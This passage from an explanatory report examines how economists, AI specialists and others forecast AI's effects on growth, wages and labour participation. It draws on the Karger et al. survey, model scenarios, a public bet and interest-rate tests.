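Rising wages are not enough to show whether machines will go on raising the demand for labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before a collapse as well as on a path where they rise forever, so another five years of wage growth would be compatible with both. Better evidence would come from places where AI is already cheap and capable.

If complementarity lasts, people in occupations where AI does most of the tasks should keep earning more as AI gets cheaper, as radiologists have. The gap for young workers should stop growing or be offset by better jobs elsewhere, and people who leave exposed occupations should find work at similar pay. The labour share should level off while the use of AI spreads. Evidence from a single occupation would prove little, since weavers and bank tellers both did well for decades. The same result across many occupations,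 after several generations of AI models, would be much stronger evidence.

Machines would appear to have stopped raising the demand for labour if pay fell with the price of machine time and the employment gap spread from young workers to experienced ones. Under Kording and Marinescu's test, another sign would be a growing share of people in physical jobs, with pay in those jobs falling as newcomers move into them. A labour share that dropped fastest in the industries and countries that used AI most would be stronger evidence than the national decline, which has too many other possible causes.

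The most direct test of the claim that people always keep some valuable tasks would be to record how long people do each new task before a machine does it more cheaply. Weavers kept their work for several decades after spinning machines arrived. If new tasks now stay with people for years, workers have time to learn them and employers have reason to provide training. If they stay for only months, new tasks could keep appearing at the usual rate and still provide very little work.

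## What economists expect from AI, and why

Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, conducted an unusually detailed survey of what economists expect from AI. Most economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but they forecast that the economy would grow only slightly faster than it does today.

### The survey

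The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the questions, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which changed the results little, but they couldn't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

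Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Average chance given by economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
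| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% |

Economists thus gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress. The AI specialists' figure was almost the same, at 62 percent.

The next table gives each group's median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average for 2025–2029 or 2045–2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was about 62 percent in early 2026.

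| | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 | Growth by 2030 after rapid progress | Growth by 2050 after rapid progress | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The economists' main forecast of 2.5 percent is modest, but it is above eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

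Economists expect rapid AI progress to have larger effects on workers. Labour force participation would fall by 7 percentage points by 2050. They expect a fall of 2.8 points even if progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing, so AI would account for the other 4.2 points or so, roughly 10 million people. Workers' share of income would fall from about 55 to 45 percent. The typical household's income would rise from about 81,000 dollars in 2023 to 100,000 dollars, growing only 0.8 percent a year, far slower than the growth they expect in total output.

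These medians don't show how uncertain economists are. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, is 1 to 7 percent.

### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also relied on base rates, or how often something has happened before. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because, as Karger and colleagues report, none has done so. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build a data centre, trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce output if it caused unrest or put many people out of work. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce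 major scientific breakthroughs.

Slow adoption is a good reason to forecast low growth in 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to use machines that already outperform people at most tasks. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected it to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Their forecast of 3.5 percent growth must therefore depend on something besides slow adoption, such as bottlenecks or a shrinking workforce.

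### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote the economist Tom Cunningham's explanation of why growth forecasts differ so much: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points. Twelve are below 3 points. The other two come from Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's GATE, in which machines eventually do nearly all work.

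Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their own respondents and came to the opposite conclusion. Each person had given a low, middle and high figure for growth, both overall and after rapid progress, along with the chance of rapid progress. From these answers they worked out what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then considered what would happen if someone picked a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's range. The variance of the results (a standard measure of spread) splits into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, the parts are:

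| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about its abilities. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the spread, and disagreement about abilities accounts for 0.2 percent.

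This doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. These differences barely affect the growth forecasts because most economists think that rapid progress would add so little to growth. A simplified forecast makes this easier to see:

average growth = chance of rapid progress × growth after it + chance of other progress × growth otherwise

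The economists' figures imply a 14 percent chance of a scenario in which growth is 3.5 percent. If growth is 2.4 percent otherwise, expected growth is 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.4, or about 2.55 percent. The table shows how this result changes with different values for the two disputed numbers.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth of 3.5% after it | Growth of 10% after it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.55% | 3.46% |
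| 50% | 2.95% | 6.20% |

Raising the chance of rapid AI progress to 50 percent adds 0.4 percentage points to the growth forecast, and raising growth after rapid progress to 10 percent adds 0.9. Making both changes adds more than 3.6 points, because the chance of rapid progress matters more when such progress would raise growth more. If rapid progress raises growth to 3.5 percent, the forecasts of economists who give it a 6.7 percent chance and those who give it a 20 percent chance differ by only 0.15 points. If it raised growth to 10 percent, their forecasts would differ by one point.

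Both sides can therefore be right about different groups of people. The economists in the survey disagree with each other mainly about economics. Between those economists and people at AI companies who expect growth above 10 percent, the effects of the two disagreements multiply.

The survey may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people imagining rapid progress may have quite different AI systems in mind, and those with the most extreme expectations may expect more than the scenario describes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because the written answers showed that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts, which also suggests that expecting more from AI doesn't by itself lead people to expect much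 more growth.

### Scenarios from Anthropic and the Dallas Fed

The extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' work for Anthropic assumes AI abilities close to those in the survey's rapid scenario. As i-SCOOP summarises it, AI does nearly all knowledge work tasks without supervision and outperforms people at the vast majority. But growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, compared with the economists' forecast of 3.3 percent. A large part of the gap must come from adoption, because the extreme scenario assumes that firms take up AI extraordinarily fast, whereas survey respondents judged the speed of adoption for themselves. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do could therefore still differ by almost 12 percentage points on annual growth.

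Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet and the middle one to the internet and electricity arriving at once. The extreme scenario has no precedent. In it, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2026).

The model assumes that the extra output will find buyers. Fortune (2026) points out that GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can produce, although workers who lose their incomes would normally spend less. The wage results are also fragile, because average wages rise in all three scenarios only if the economy can add capital easily. The State of AI reports that when Korinek and colleagues halve the parameter for how easily capital can be added, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent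 higher instead of 32, and the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Even in the middle scenario, the average wage is 1.6 percent lower. Wages in Korinek and Suh's earlier model also depended on whether investment kept pace with automation.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has published a chart with an even wider range. According to AIgazine, it shows paths for American income per person up to 2050, compared with average growth of about 1.9 percent a year since 1870. On one path, AI raises growth to 2.1 percent for ten years, which would leave people only about 2 percent richer than the old trend. On another, which the chart labels a "benign singularity", income shoots upwards, and on a third it collapses. Including the last two shows that a central bank considers them worth discussing, but it doesn't mean the bank is forecasting them.

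### A warning alongside modest forecasts

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation. The statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cunningham and Korinek organised the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years."

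The statement is consistent with a forecast of 2.5 percent growth because it describes a possibility, while the forecast is a median. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance can expect ordinary growth and still want to prepare for the loss of 10 million jobs, just as people insure their houses against much less likely fires. Preparation takes time, so it has to begin before anyone knows which scenario is coming. In the survey, 72 percent of economists supported paying for displaced workers to retrain and 62 percent supported more generous unemployment insurance, but only 14 percent wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job.

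Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he has forecast that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. He said there was an "urgent need to redirect AI" so that it benefits workers. These views are consistent because, in his framework with Pascual Restrepo, a mediocre machine can hurt workers more than an excellent one. A small productivity gain is therefore no reason for him to worry less, and his signature is not evidence that he now expects much faster growth.

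### The wager on 15 percent growth

Benjamin Moll's bet gives a rough idea of how confident the two sides are. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, he agrees to pay $40,000 if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill pays him $10,000. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds, for a total of $240,000 against $60,000. Growth counts only if it takes output per person 15 percent above its previous peak, so recovery from a recession alone wouldn't be enough.

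At these odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll presumably thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill presumably thinks it is higher, but their estimates could be as close as 15 and 25 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine and important.

The bet is a poor test of whether a sudden shift is coming, because the 15 percent threshold is so high. Six years of 10 percent growth would make Americans 77 percent richer, and Moll would still win. Any bet on an economic explosion also has the problem that the winners would probably be much richer when they collected, and so would need the money less. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, which partly avoids this problem, but investors face it too.

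### What interest rates imply

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. If investors believed in either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise long before it happened. The formula is the saving rule from growth theory, rearranged and with the risk of death added:

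real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + η × growth in consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and η again measures how much people dislike having less now and more later. Expecting growth of 10 percent instead of 2 raises the real rate by 8 percentage points if η is 1 and by 16 if η is 2.

Long-term rates have been far lower than that. In 2025, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid about 2.5 percent a year above inflation. In 2021 they had paid slightly less than inflation, but central banks then raised interest rates sharply and governments borrowed heavily, so the increase can be explained without AI.

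The test is good at detecting confidence in an explosion but poor at detecting a modest chance of one. A bond also pays out if growth stays ordinary, and its owner values the money more in that case because they are poorer than in an explosion, so that outcome strongly affects the bond's price. The table applies the formula to a 30-year bond with η at 1, for investors who see some chance of 10 percent growth throughout the 30 years and otherwise expect 2 percent.

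| Chance of 10% growth for 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 5.7 points |
| 100% | 8.0 points |

Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can move rates by half a point. So even if investors agreed with the economists that rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, and expected 10 percent growth if it happened, no one could tell from bond prices.

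Other objections concern the formula itself. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. If most of the gains went to a few people, other savers' consumption might hardly grow. Money could become more useful to the rich if AI invented things they badly wanted, such as treatments for ageing. And few investors can afford to hold a bet against the bond market for decades, so prices may not reflect what the best-informed people believe. These objections weaken the test considerably, although a growth explosion would give firms very profitable uses for borrowed money, which should push rates up.

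Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, also use investment to study investors' growth expectations. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud computing companies plan to raise their yearly capital spending by 500 billion dollars above the 2026 level. Investors don't have to expect explosive growth to justify this increase. If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value each year and its owners want a 10 percent return, 500 billion dollars' worth of it has to earn 150 billion a year, about half a percent of US GDP.

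### Evidence, habit and the choice of model

Economists have good evidence for their near-term caution. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's measured effects on productivity and jobs were still small in mid-2026, and little time remains before 2030. The macroeconomists in the survey that Econbrowser reported in December 2026 also expected ordinary growth to continue. They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, so they worried at least as much about AI disappointing investors as about it transforming the economy.

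Professional habit probably explains less about economists' growth forecasts than critics of economics suggest, because economists and the other three groups all forecast 2.4 or 2.5 percent for 2030. Everyone saw charts of past growth while answering, and Karger and colleagues admit that this may have tied the forecasts too closely to history. That bias would not be peculiar to economists. Training may matter more for the distant future, since when asked about growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress, economists gave the lowest forecast and AI specialists the highest.

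Habit more clearly influences published forecasts, because economists borrow numbers from each other. Cunningham's notes show that International Monetary Fund researchers reused Acemoglu's figures for profitable adoption and cost savings in a forecast for Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also used his adoption figure. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year based on two earlier estimates, one of them from Goldman Sachs. The agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

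The choice of model can raise or lower forecasts, and some modellers discount their own results. The GATE model can produce growth of 30 percent a year, but Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he doesn't expect the United States to average that rate over the next ten years.

The economists' 3.5 percent growth forecast for 2050 has the weakest support, because nobody has observed an economy with machines that outperform people at most tasks. One way to check it is to use Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, assuming that machines become infinitely productive in part of the economy, the gain arrives evenly over 25 years, and growth would otherwise be 2.4 percent.

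| Part of the economy affected | Growth with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks | Growth with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 9.2% |

The economists' forecast is close to the lowest figure in the table. But in the rapid scenario AI outperforms people at most physical and mental tasks, so half of the economy looks like a low estimate. The calculation also leaves out faster research and any displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks, both of which would raise growth. Laws or customs that kept AI out of much of the economy for decades would lower growth.
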